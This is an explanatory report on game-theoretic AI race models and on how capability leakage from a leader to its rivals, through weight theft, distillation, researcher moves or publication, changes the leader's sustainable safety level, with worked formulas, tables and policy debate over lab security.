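# Leakage in AI race models: how the spread of a leader's capability to rivals affects safety

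## The basic race model: capability, safety and enmity

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical description of developers competing to build a powerful AI system first, in which each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Researchers use these models to study when competition makes an accident more likely. Many of the models assume that one developer's technical ability does not spread to others. In practice, a rival can steal a system's files, imitate a product or read a published paper. This leakage narrows the leader's lead, which may push the leader to take fewer precautions to stay ahead. It also makes finishing first less valuable, which may weaken the incentive to race. These effects work in opposite directions and are easiest to see by comparison with a model without leakage.

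The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls it foundational, and much of the later work examines what happens when one of its assumptions is changed.

### The set-up

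Each developer has a capability, a number between 0 and some maximum μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes it as the speed at which a developer could build the AI, given its talent, money and other resources, if it took no precautions. Each developer then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow development, a developer's score in the race is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

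The model subtracts safety from capability, so it measures both in the same units. One unit is the extra capability a developer would need to offset going from no precautions to full precautions. A leader whose capability exceeds its closest rival's by 0.4 can therefore take 40% of full precautions and still tie with a rival that takes none. The difference between their capabilities, before safety is subtracted, is the capability gap, written Δ (delta).

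The winner deploys its AI. All goes well with probability s, the winner's safety level, and with probability 1 − s there is a disaster, which harms everyone equally. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because the losers never deploy anything.

Armstrong and colleagues assign a value of 1 to a developer's own safe win and 0 to a disaster. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the developer's enmity, from 0 to 1. At e = 0 a developer does not care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues interpret an enmity of 0.4 to mean that a developer regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. If the winner has safety s, its expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

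Enmity, e, can be high even between competitors who don't hate each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for a high e. The first is that the competitors may be old rivals. For example, the United States took risks over the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and presumably would have taken fewer if the competitor had been Britain. The second is that the technology may be so powerful that losing hurts whoever the winner is. When the stakes are low, as in a race to build a slightly better tank, even bitter enemies have little reason to cut corners.

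Armstrong and colleagues predict what the developers will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each developer, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. In this model, the equilibrium often isn't good for anyone.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader chooses some safety level s, and the follower has two options.

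It can let the leader win. The follower then expects (1 − e)s.

The follower can instead undercut the leader by taking fewer precautions. To get the higher score, it has to make up the whole gap this way, so its safety must fall just below s − Δ. It then wins and expects a payoff of just under s − Δ, because its own low safety determines the chance of a disaster.

Undercutting pays only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

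So a leader that sets its safety above Δ/e invites the follower to jump ahead, and a leader at or below that level is secure. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the most that the leader can sustain is

**s = min(1, Δ/e)**,

the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the gap to enmity. With more than two developers only the closest rival matters, as everyone further back has more ground to make up.

If Δ = 0.4 and e = 0.8, a moderate lead and fairly intense rivalry, the leader's safety is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If the leader tried 0.6, the follower could win with safety just under 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2, compared with 0.12 from losing. If the leader chose 0.45, the follower would get less than 0.05 by undercutting and 0.09 by losing, so it would not undercut, and the leader would have given up safety unnecessarily.

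The leader's safety level of 0.5 has two parts. The first 0.4 comes from the lead alone, since at that level even a follower that took no precautions could not overtake it. The remaining 0.1 comes from the follower's reluctance to win the race if winning would almost certainly cause a disaster, and this reluctance grows as enmity falls. The same lead would produce complete safety at e = 0.4, as would a lead of 0.8 at the original enmity. If two developers are equally capable and there is any enmity between them, competition reduces both their safety levels to zero.

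This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result. They argue briefly that when the leader's safety level is Δ/e, the follower gains nothing by competing harder, because winning would not make up for the extra risk. They do not rule out other equilibria, and others exist. The follower's score limits how far the leader can raise its safety, and that score could take various values. In the example, suppose the follower takes no precautions. The leader's best reply is then a safety level of 0.4 (if ties go to the leader), and the follower has no reason to change because it would lose anyway. Every leader safety level from Δ to Δ/e, here from 0.4 to 0.5, belongs to some equilibrium of this kind.

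The equilibria at the lower end of the range rest on an odd threat, though. A follower that takes no precautions would not want to win, because its victory would mean certain disaster. It can choose to take none only because it expects to lose. If we rule out choices that can never help the follower and sometimes hurt it, only the top of the range remains. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a second reason to choose it. They study a version of the race in which luck plays some part and prove that it has exactly one equilibrium. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety tends to min(1, Δ/e) and the follower's to (1 − e) times that. In the example, the follower's safety ends up at 0.1. Its score then equals the leader's, so it puts as much pressure on the leader as it can without wanting to win.

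### What the developers know

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions, in which developers know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, not even their own. They thought the third was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what money and people they had but had little idea how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

In the case without any knowledge, all n developers are in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one developer lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and turning a loss into a win is worth s × e. But it also runs an extra risk of δ in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), again capped at 1.

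A developer that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to the same ceiling, so less capable developers take more risk. Under full knowledge, the formula from the last section applies, and the overall risk is an average over all the gaps that chance might produce. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Their formulas give the following disaster risks. The first row is the base case, and each row below it changes one quantity from that case.

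| Developers | μ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

A larger μ always lowers the risk. When teams' capabilities vary widely, capability tends to decide who wins, and skimping on precautions helps a team little. When μ is near 0, skimping decides the race, and the only equilibrium has no precautions at all. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches that reward risk-taking less.

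Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster in every condition, and "Racing to the Precipice" describes enmity as something people can reduce through trust-building, joint projects or shared discoveries.

Adding developers raises the risk when none of them knows any developer's capability, including its own, and when all of them know every developer's capability. With full knowledge, the risk rises because the average gap between the best two of n developers is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows. When each developer knows only its own capability, adding developers does not always raise the risk. At μ = 10 and enmity 0.8, going from two developers to five cuts it from about 1% to about 0.2%, because the winner is then reckless only if all five are weak. Under full knowledge, the same change raises the risk from 8% to 18%.

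The paper's surprising finding is that the race is never more dangerous when developers know no one's capability, including their own, than when they know more. In the base case, it is safer for developers to know only their own capability than to know everyone's, but the order reverses in the row with μ = 1. When μ is large, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous because two strong developers with similar capabilities are enough to start a contest in cutting safety. If developers know only their own capability, the danger arises only when all of them are weak.

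### Races that a lead does not settle

In all of this the higher score wins for certain. Research rarely works so cleanly, and Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about states racing for military technology, replace the certainty with odds. If the leader's score exceeds the follower's by d, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, every competitor has the same chance of winning, whatever anyone does. As m approaches infinity, the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the slightest lead guarantees a win.

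Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer to success another month's work would bring them. Physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work fairly well. Funding increased sharply and the research became secret. The researchers interpret this as a rise in decisiveness, though they acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure.

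With odds in place of certainty, each developer weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly more dangerous win. Write P for a developer's own chance of winning. It stops cutting safety at the point where

own safety − (1 − e) × rival's safety = 1 / (m × (1 − P)),

or stays at full safety if that point lies above 1. Solving the two conditions together for the example with Δ = 0.4 and e = 0.8 gives these values.

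| Decisiveness m | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 67% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 78% | 56% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 88% | 59% |
| no limit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 100% | 50% |

In the basic model, then, most of the danger arises when performance decides the race. When luck matters a good deal, cutting corners improves a side's chance of winning so little that both sides stay careful. From about m = 10 upwards, the simple formula comes close to the leader's safety but understates the disaster risk, because it ignores the follower, which is more reckless and sometimes wins. The small decline in risk at the highest values of m also appears in simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where risk climbs steeply with m and then falls slightly beyond about 20.

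The two models differ most when developers are equally capable. In the basic model, they abandon safety entirely. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with m = 5 and enmity 0.8, each keeps a safety level of 0.5. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, they pointed to AI labs that at the time regularly published capability results yet invested significantly in safety, which the basic model would not predict. They attribute this to uncertain progress. They also find that it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities only in highly decisive races.

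### What the model leaves out

Most obviously, the basic model leaves out time. Developers choose a safety level once, their scores decide the winner, and the race ends. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) class it among static models with a finite, known endpoint. They object that such models cannot show how incentives change as knowledge accumulates, or whether the threat of returning to the race could hold an agreement together. A leader in the basic model also cannot slow down for a while and speed up later. Questions about pacing only make sense in a model like the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms choose a speed at every date, from a full pause to flat-out racing. Some of the older conclusions still hold when time is added. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states wait and learn before they deploy, and higher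 enmity again raises the risk when it has any effect.

The model also assumes that only the winner deploys its AI, so if that AI works safely, no other can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety, with the winner's weight between a half and one. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, for two reasons. The loser has usually taken fewer precautions, and each side's own caution counts for less, so each is less cautious.

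Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a disaster at 0 and let enmity range up to 1, the level at which a developer considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. They mention enmity above 1 but exclude it. The model represents a disaster far worse than any defeat as very low enmity. At e = 0.01, a rival's win is only 1% as bad as a disaster, and a lead of 0.01 is enough for complete safety. Enmity therefore combines how much a developer minds losing with how much it fears a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues use a separate variable for each. In their model, two states either pause, with full safety, or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe may exceed the entire benefit of a safe win. If that harm is great enough, pausing serves each state's own interest. The risk figures above assume enmity of 0.4 or 0.8, so they overstate the danger among developers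 who think of the disaster as human extinction and of a rival's win as a small loss by comparison.

The model's most important omission for leakage is any change in capability during the race. It assigns each developer a random capability at the start, independently of the others, and keeps it fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this assumption because, they argue, such races are too short for states to add much to their resources. But a rival can gain capability without adding resources of its own, for example through espionage, which by one estimate they cite brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

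Armstrong and colleagues suggest that competitors share technologies and discoveries as one way to reduce enmity. Their formula for the leader's safety divides Δ by e, so lowering e lets the leader choose more safety. But discoveries that pass from a leader to a follower can also narrow Δ, which reduces safety, and they do not address this effect.

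## What counts as leakage and where it enters a model

Capability leakage is capability that reaches a rival without the rival doing the research behind it. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) splits a follower's progress into its own research and "algorithmic diffusion", the knowledge that arrives from the leader. The follower may still have to pay for spies, accounts or computing time, and it needs engineers who can use the result. But if it makes the same discovery independently, nothing has leaked, even if the gap closes quickly.

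Permission plays no part in this definition. A licence, a published paper and a burglary can all narrow the gap by the same amount.

### Four kinds of parameter

The simplest way to include leakage in a race model is as a one-off transfer of a share λ (lambda) of the capability gap to the follower. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2 and the follower's is 0.8, so the gap Δ is 0.4. If λ = 0.25, the follower gains a quarter of the gap and its capability rises to 0.9. The leader's capability stays at 1.2, so the gap falls to 0.3. In general, the new gap is (1 − λ)Δ. Because λ cannot exceed 1, this kind of leak can at most bring the follower level with the leader.

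In a model that runs over time, a rate is more natural. This report uses δ throughout for the diffusion rate, the share of the remaining gap that leaks each month. If nothing else moves the gap, a rate of δ over T months is equivalent to a one-off share of λ = 1 − exp(−δT). Gan uses a rate of about 10.6% a month, based on assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how soon it could catch up. At that rate, 47% of the gap leaks in six months and 72% in a year. Comparing a monthly rate with a one-off share therefore requires specifying how long the race lasts.

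With a release delay, the leader has each finding to itself for a fixed number of months, and then everyone has it. The follower is never further behind in time than the delay, but the gap in capability also depends on how fast the leader is moving. If the delay is six months, a leader that gains 0.05 a month is at most 0.3 ahead, and a leader that pauses loses its whole lead within six months. If findings leak at a monthly rate instead, leakage alone never quite closes the gap. Economists have modeled a milder delay for ordinary companies. In *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (2019), investment becomes cheaper for the second firm a certain time after the first has invested.

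Prize leakage, β (beta), changes the payoffs but not the gap. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a developer receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The basic model uses enmity, e, in place of W, so a safe loss without leakage is worth 1 − e. If a share β of the advantage passes to the losers, a safe loss is worth 1 − (1 − β)e, as if enmity had fallen to (1 − β)e. With e = 0.8 and β = 0.25, this effective enmity is 0.6.

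Leakage weakens the reason to race much less if it only lowers the winner's payoff than if the losers gain, because the winner then also has less to lose in a disaster. For example, if imitators drive down prices and nobody else's profits rise, the winner gets 0.8 and the loser still gets 0.2. Since a disaster is worth 0, the reason to race depends on the ratio of these payoffs. A rival's win is worth a quarter of one's own, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75.

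*Research Joint Ventures* (2022), an economic model of firms choosing research projects, assumes that when one firm has succeeded and its rival has not, the rival obtains the innovation with probability σ. For a developer that cares only about its average payoff, a 25% chance that the losers get the whole advantage is equivalent to the losers getting a quarter of it for certain. Either form of prize leakage can affect precautions only if developers expect it, because they choose their safety levels before anyone has won.

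Leakage can raise or lower safety depending on which of these parameters it changes, so a single figure for leakage may not show whether the race has become more dangerous. With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level, Δ/e, starts at 0.5. If a quarter of the gap leaks, the safety level falls to 0.375. If a quarter of the prize leaks to the losers instead, it rises to 0.67.

### Information, safety methods and sabotage

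A rival can learn how far ahead the leader is without becoming any more capable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a deployment lag. The lag resembles a release delay, except that when it ends the competitor has learned the firm's position and gained none of its capability. In the basic model, Δ stays the same and the developers move from one knowledge condition to another, for example from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's. The information doesn't have to be true. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere perception that an adversary is months from a breakthrough could destabilise the international order, because rivals will act on rumours. Theft often leaks both capability and information, since a spy who copies a design also learns how far the work has got.

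Safety methods can also spread to a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that early versions of the links were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. A transfer like this makes the follower safer and leaves Δ unchanged. In Gan's model, safety knowledge does not affect the speed of the follower's progress. If the follower matches the leader's safety research during a 36-month joint pause, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, and the follower could not catch up any sooner.

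In practice, some safety techniques also improve performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They distinguish the risk that joint safety work advances the whole frontier from the risk that it helps a rival catch up. Only catching up reduces Δ. Even a method with no effect on performance can help a follower in a race where caution slows developers down. If precautions cause less delay, the follower can move faster while being as careful as before.

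Sabotage narrows the gap by lowering the leader instead of raising the follower. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attacks, or the threat of them, can prevent advanced developers from rushing forward and make a big capability advantage harder to achieve. In the basic model, taking 0.1 from the leader has the same effect on the leader's safety level as giving 0.1 to the follower, because that level depends only on Δ and e. But sabotage tends to delay the earliest finish date, whereas a leak may bring it forward. Sabotage also cuts the leader's advantage over every rival at once, and it can push the leader into second place.

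### Five cases

The table gives the most direct classification of five cases. Most of them are open to dispute.

| Case | What moves | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| A rival steals the weights shortly before the decisive system is finished | λ | One rival |
| A rival steals the weights after deployment | β | One rival |
| A rival trains on the model's outputs | δ after a release delay, and β | Any rival with access |
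| A researcher changes employer | λ, plus a loss to the leader | One rival |
| The leader and its rivals publish all findings immediately | Release delay of zero, and β | Everyone |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But capability in the basic race model is the speed at which a developer could build the decisive system, and a copy of an unfinished system does not include the skill to finish it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the spies in the American atomic bomb project, finds that designs and engineering details are much easier to pass on than research taste, the sense of which directions are promising. The size of λ would therefore depend on how much of the remaining work the stolen model could do, and even a theft just before the finish might not put λ close to 1.

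The timing of leakage also matters. Suppose the leader has already settled on a safety level of 0.5, and a secret theft then cuts its lead from 0.4 to 0.3. The follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2, compared with 0.1 from losing. The risk of disaster is then about 80%. If both had known about the theft before choosing their safety levels, the risk would have been 62.5%.

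Whether a theft counts as coming before or after the finish depends on what the race is for. Soviet spies were reporting on methods of uranium separation by the spring of 1945, before the first atomic test, and the Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. If the race was to build the first bomb, the theft did not change who won but shortened the American monopoly, which makes it prize leakage. If the race was for lasting nuclear superiority, it was still going on in 1949, and the theft reduced the gap.

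The same question arises when a rival steals an AI system after deployment. If that system is one in a series, the theft reduces the leader's gap at the start of the next round. It also violates the basic model's assumption that losers never deploy anything, because the thief now runs a copy, possibly with fewer precautions. Neither λ nor β accounts for the extra danger. To capture that danger, a model would need to include the loser's safety too, as Emery-Xu and colleagues do with their weighted average.

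There is far more evidence about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. In September 2026, the US government agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which calls distillation the core of their strategy and credits it with significantly shorter development times and lower costs.

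A monthly rate fits distillation better than a one-off share, because each release gives rivals something new to copy. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the companion page to an October 2026 report by an American think tank, reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. Rivals cannot query models that a company keeps internal, which delays distillation until release. Because the original is already on sale, a cheap imitation also reduces its profits, so β rises with δ.

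Nobody has a good measurement of how much capability passes this way. SCSP cautions that the counts of exchanges are the AI companies' own allegations and that benchmark scores cannot separate copying from Chinese engineering gains. On its chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, so the lead grew while the campaigns were under way. This could happen if the leader was advancing faster than its capability leaked, so we can infer little about δ from the lead alone.

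The agencies' account also has a problem with dates, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI only released GPT-5 in August 2025. Moonshot's alleged sources include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had itself published. SCSP treats authorisation as the key distinction, which would put learning from an open model in a different category from using fraudulent accounts to copy a model. In a race model both count as leakage, because the rival gains capability either way.

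Benchmark scores may overstate how much capability a student model gains from its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher's score and still lack abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. But *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher able to recite its own training data can pass some of that costly data on to the student. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lose the original's safeguards. If so, Δ falls and the follower's precautions do not improve.

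A researcher who changes employer can take tacit knowledge that spies struggle to copy. "Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance" suggests that spies could move people for this reason, but notes that mistrust limited how useful Soviet agents such as George Koval were once they had left America. A company that hires openly has less reason to mistrust its recruits. The leader also loses a researcher, which narrows the gap further, as mild sabotage would. If the follower gains 0.05 and the leader loses 0.05, the gap shrinks by 0.1. It is debatable where the leakage ends. Discoveries that the researcher makes in the new job are the follower's own research, even if they rest on judgement developed while working for the leader. When people move frequently in both directions, separate rates for each direction describe the leakage better than a single λ.

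A release delay of zero represents full, immediate publication better than λ = 1 does. A single leak with λ = 1 removes the whole gap, but the two developers, now equal, can still get ahead of each other, and in the basic model they give up all precautions. With a delay of zero, every later finding leaks at once too, so no one can get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that labs in that case slow to the pace they would choose jointly. Gan notes that real releases come with a lag, that labs keep some research private and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

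### A leak to one rival and a leak to all

The effect of a leak also depends on who receives it. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.0 and two rivals have 0.6 and 0.3. In the basic model, only the closest rival limits the leader's safety, so Δ is 0.4. If a quarter of the leader's advantage over the weakest developer leaks to that developer alone, its capability rises to 0.475 and Δ doesn't change. If half leaks, the weakest developer reaches 0.65, overtakes the middle developer and reduces Δ to 0.35. If half of the leader's advantage over each rival leaks to both, they reach 0.8 and 0.65, and Δ falls to 0.2.

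The same reasoning applies when followers share with each other. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is closing the gap with the United States. To the extent that Chinese developers are learning from one another, this is leakage among followers. It narrows the gap between the leader and its closest rival only if that rival gains more than the leader, who can also download the models.

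A developer may also get back improved versions of what it publishes. Belenzon (2006), in *Knowledge Flow and Sequential Innovation*, shows that spillovers can raise an inventor's returns if they feed back into the inventor's later research, but always lower them if the inventor does not benefit from what others build. Publication makes this feedback possible. A rival that steals in secret has a strong incentive to keep its improvements to itself and the stolen material from everyone else, since its share of the prize would shrink if others had that material.

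Even a public release can leak more to one rival than to the rest. On 11 August 1945, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb, but deliberately left out important details. The Soviet Union used the report as a general guide and filled in some of the gaps with information from its spies.

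## How a shorter lead pushes the leader to cut safety

When part of the leader's capability leaks to the follower, the follower needs to give up less safety to overtake. The leader must then take fewer precautions to stay ahead. This change in safety is the gap effect. To isolate it, suppose leakage does not change the payoffs, so enmity e stays the same, and both developers know about the leak before they choose their safety levels. The results below are calculations that extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues and do not come from their paper.

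If a share λ of the gap leaks, the gap falls from Δ to (1 − λ)Δ. The follower's choice is otherwise the same as in the basic model, so it now gains by undercutting only if s > (1 − λ)Δ/e. The most safety that the leader can sustain is therefore

**s = min(1, (1 − λ)Δ/e)**.

With a capability gap of Δ = 0.4 and e = 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.5 without leakage. If a leak halves the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If the leader stayed at 0.5, the follower would choose a lower safety level and win. At 0.25 the leader still wins, so in this model a partial leak makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it.

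The size of the effect depends on how much luck there is in the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version with decisiveness m = 5, halving the same gap raises the disaster risk only from 39% to 47%. Under some assumptions, close races are safer than lopsided ones.

### The average over possible leads

The calculation so far takes the lead as given, but leakage also fits quite easily into Armstrong and colleagues' average over all possible leads.

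If two developers' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the gap Δ between them has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ², so small gaps are more common than large ones. The average gap is μ/3. Leakage multiplies every gap by 1 − λ, which shrinks the largest possible gap from μ to (1 − λ)μ but keeps the shape of the distribution. Leakage therefore affects the leader's safety exactly as replacing μ with M = (1 − λ)μ would.

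If M is no larger than e, no leader has a big enough gap to exceed full safety. The leader's safety is always (1 − λ)Δ/e, which averages (1 − λ)μ/(3e), so

expected risk = 1 − (1 − λ)μ/(3e).

With μ = e = 1, the risk is 1 − 1/3, or 67%, without leakage. When half the gap leaks, it is 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

If M is larger than e, some leaders have more than enough lead for full safety. The formula then needs an extra term, because safety cannot go above 1:

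expected risk = 1 − M/(3e) + (M − e)³/(3eM²).

The table applies these formulas to two developers with μ = 2 and e = 0.8.

| Share of the gap that leaks | Expected disaster risk | Races in which the leader takes full precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 79% | 0% |

Leakage that closes the first quarter of the gap adds 9 percentage points of risk, while closing the third quarter adds 20. Early leakage does less harm on average because some of it shortens leads that were longer than the leader needed.

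### Leaks that cost nothing

A leader with Δ greater than e keeps full safety as long as (1 − λ)Δ is at least e, which is the same as λ being no more than 1 − e/Δ.

Suppose a leader is 1.6 ahead, enmity is still 0.8, and each of four thefts gives the follower 0.4. The first two thefts cut the lead to 1.2 and then 0.8, and the leader still takes full precautions. The third cuts the lead to 0.4 and raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50%. The fourth removes the lead altogether, and the risk reaches 100%. A leader that judged leaks only by the harm from the first two thefts would wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

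The result that some leaks do not reduce safety depends on the assumption that precautions have a limit, beyond which more time adds no safety. If useful safety work always remains, even a leader with a very long lead loses some safety from the first theft.

### Security as a safety measure

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this reasoning into a policy argument in 2024. He wanted American AI labs to protect their secrets much better, partly so that the United States would have time to make its AI safe. His argument needs five premises:

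1. American labs are well ahead of Chinese ones, or would be if they kept their research secret.
2. Their security is too weak to stop a determined state, so most of this lead will leak.
3. Better security would prevent the leak without slowing the labs down too much.
4. A longer lead leaves more time to make advanced AI safe.
5. The leader would use the time for that.

Aschenbrenner thought it would matter little if someone stole the weights of GPT-4. He was more concerned about algorithmic secrets, the methods that labs use to train better models. The methods that labs discover now will go into every later system, and he estimated that they could help China as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power would. So an early leak can do harm even if the stolen system is soon obsolete. He worried most about the theft of an AI able to do AI research, just before such systems start to accelerate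 progress dramatically. He argued that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could take perhaps six extra months for safety research at that point, which it could not do with a lead of one or two months.

The evidence that labs are insecure is fairly strong. *Against racing to AGI* opposes Aschenbrenner's broader view but agrees with him on this point. It reports that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A few months of quick fixes are unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, describes how a cybersecurity startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts.

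Whether security is worth the slowdown it causes depends on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner accepts that strict measures might slow a lab by 10%, and argues that progress at 90% speed is much better than losing everything to theft. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2 and the follower's is 0.8. A 10% slowdown lowers the leader's capability to 1.08 and the gap from 0.4 to 0.28, which supports a safety level of 0.35. If security stops all leakage, it makes the race safer whenever more than 30% of the gap would otherwise have leaked. If half would have leaked, the leader's safety without security would have been only 0.25, so Aschenbrenner is right in that case. But if the follower's capability is 1.1, the same slowdown puts the leader behind. Security is then a poor way for one developer to increase safety, although a government could require it of all its labs, which is roughly what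 Aschenbrenner has in mind.

Even perfect security only preserves the leader's existing lead. In the running example, that still means a 50% chance of disaster. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* objects that the American government could do everything Aschenbrenner asks and still fail, because superintelligence might need much less computing power than he expects. Rivals could then build it without stealing anything. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. If Lifland is right, preventing theft helps but can't replace an international agreement.

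Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument about export controls on chips in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). These controls slow the follower's own research instead of stopping leaks. Amodei proposed that democracies could "spend" part of a clear lead on learning how AI models work internally before building much more powerful ones. He thought one or two years might be enough to make a difference. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected any slowdown to be "essentially impossible", much as the basic model predicts when Δ is zero.

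Harjas shares Aschenbrenner's concern about theft but draws a different conclusion. If a state stole an automated AI researcher, American labs would have no lead left to use for safety, so Harjas thinks it makes no sense for them to push the frontier at all until they can keep states out. The gap effect implies that theft is dangerous, but it doesn't settle whether a lab should improve its security while it races or wait to race until its security is good enough.

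### Does the leader know its lead?

The formula for the leader's safety assumes that everyone knows Δ, but leakage can reduce safety even when nobody knows who is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' no-information case, two developers both choose s = μ/(2e), capped at 1. If they expect a share λ of any gap to leak, the likely differences between them shrink, so a small cut in safety is more likely to decide the race. Their safety then falls to (1 − λ)μ/(2e), with the same cap. With μ = 2 and e = 0.8, they take full precautions as long as they expect no more than a fifth of the gap to leak. If they expect half of it to leak, they choose 0.625, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to about 38%.

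This happens only if developers expect leakage, but their expectation can be wrong. In the running example, a leader that wrongly believed half its lead had leaked would still cut its safety to 0.25.

Deliberately spending a lead on safety is harder, because the leader needs to know roughly how large its lead is. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what leading in AI means, including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Estimates can be quite vague even for a single skill. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If capability gaps are proportional to months, a leader that assumes four months when it has seven gives up about 43% of the safety it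 could have gained. If it assumes seven when it has four, it may take precautions that let the follower overtake it. The estimate also covers only models that outsiders can test, and both sides may have better ones they haven't released.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

In the basic model, the leader always uses its lead for safety because it has no other use for it. Real developers can also use a lead to earn more money, attract investors or get further ahead.

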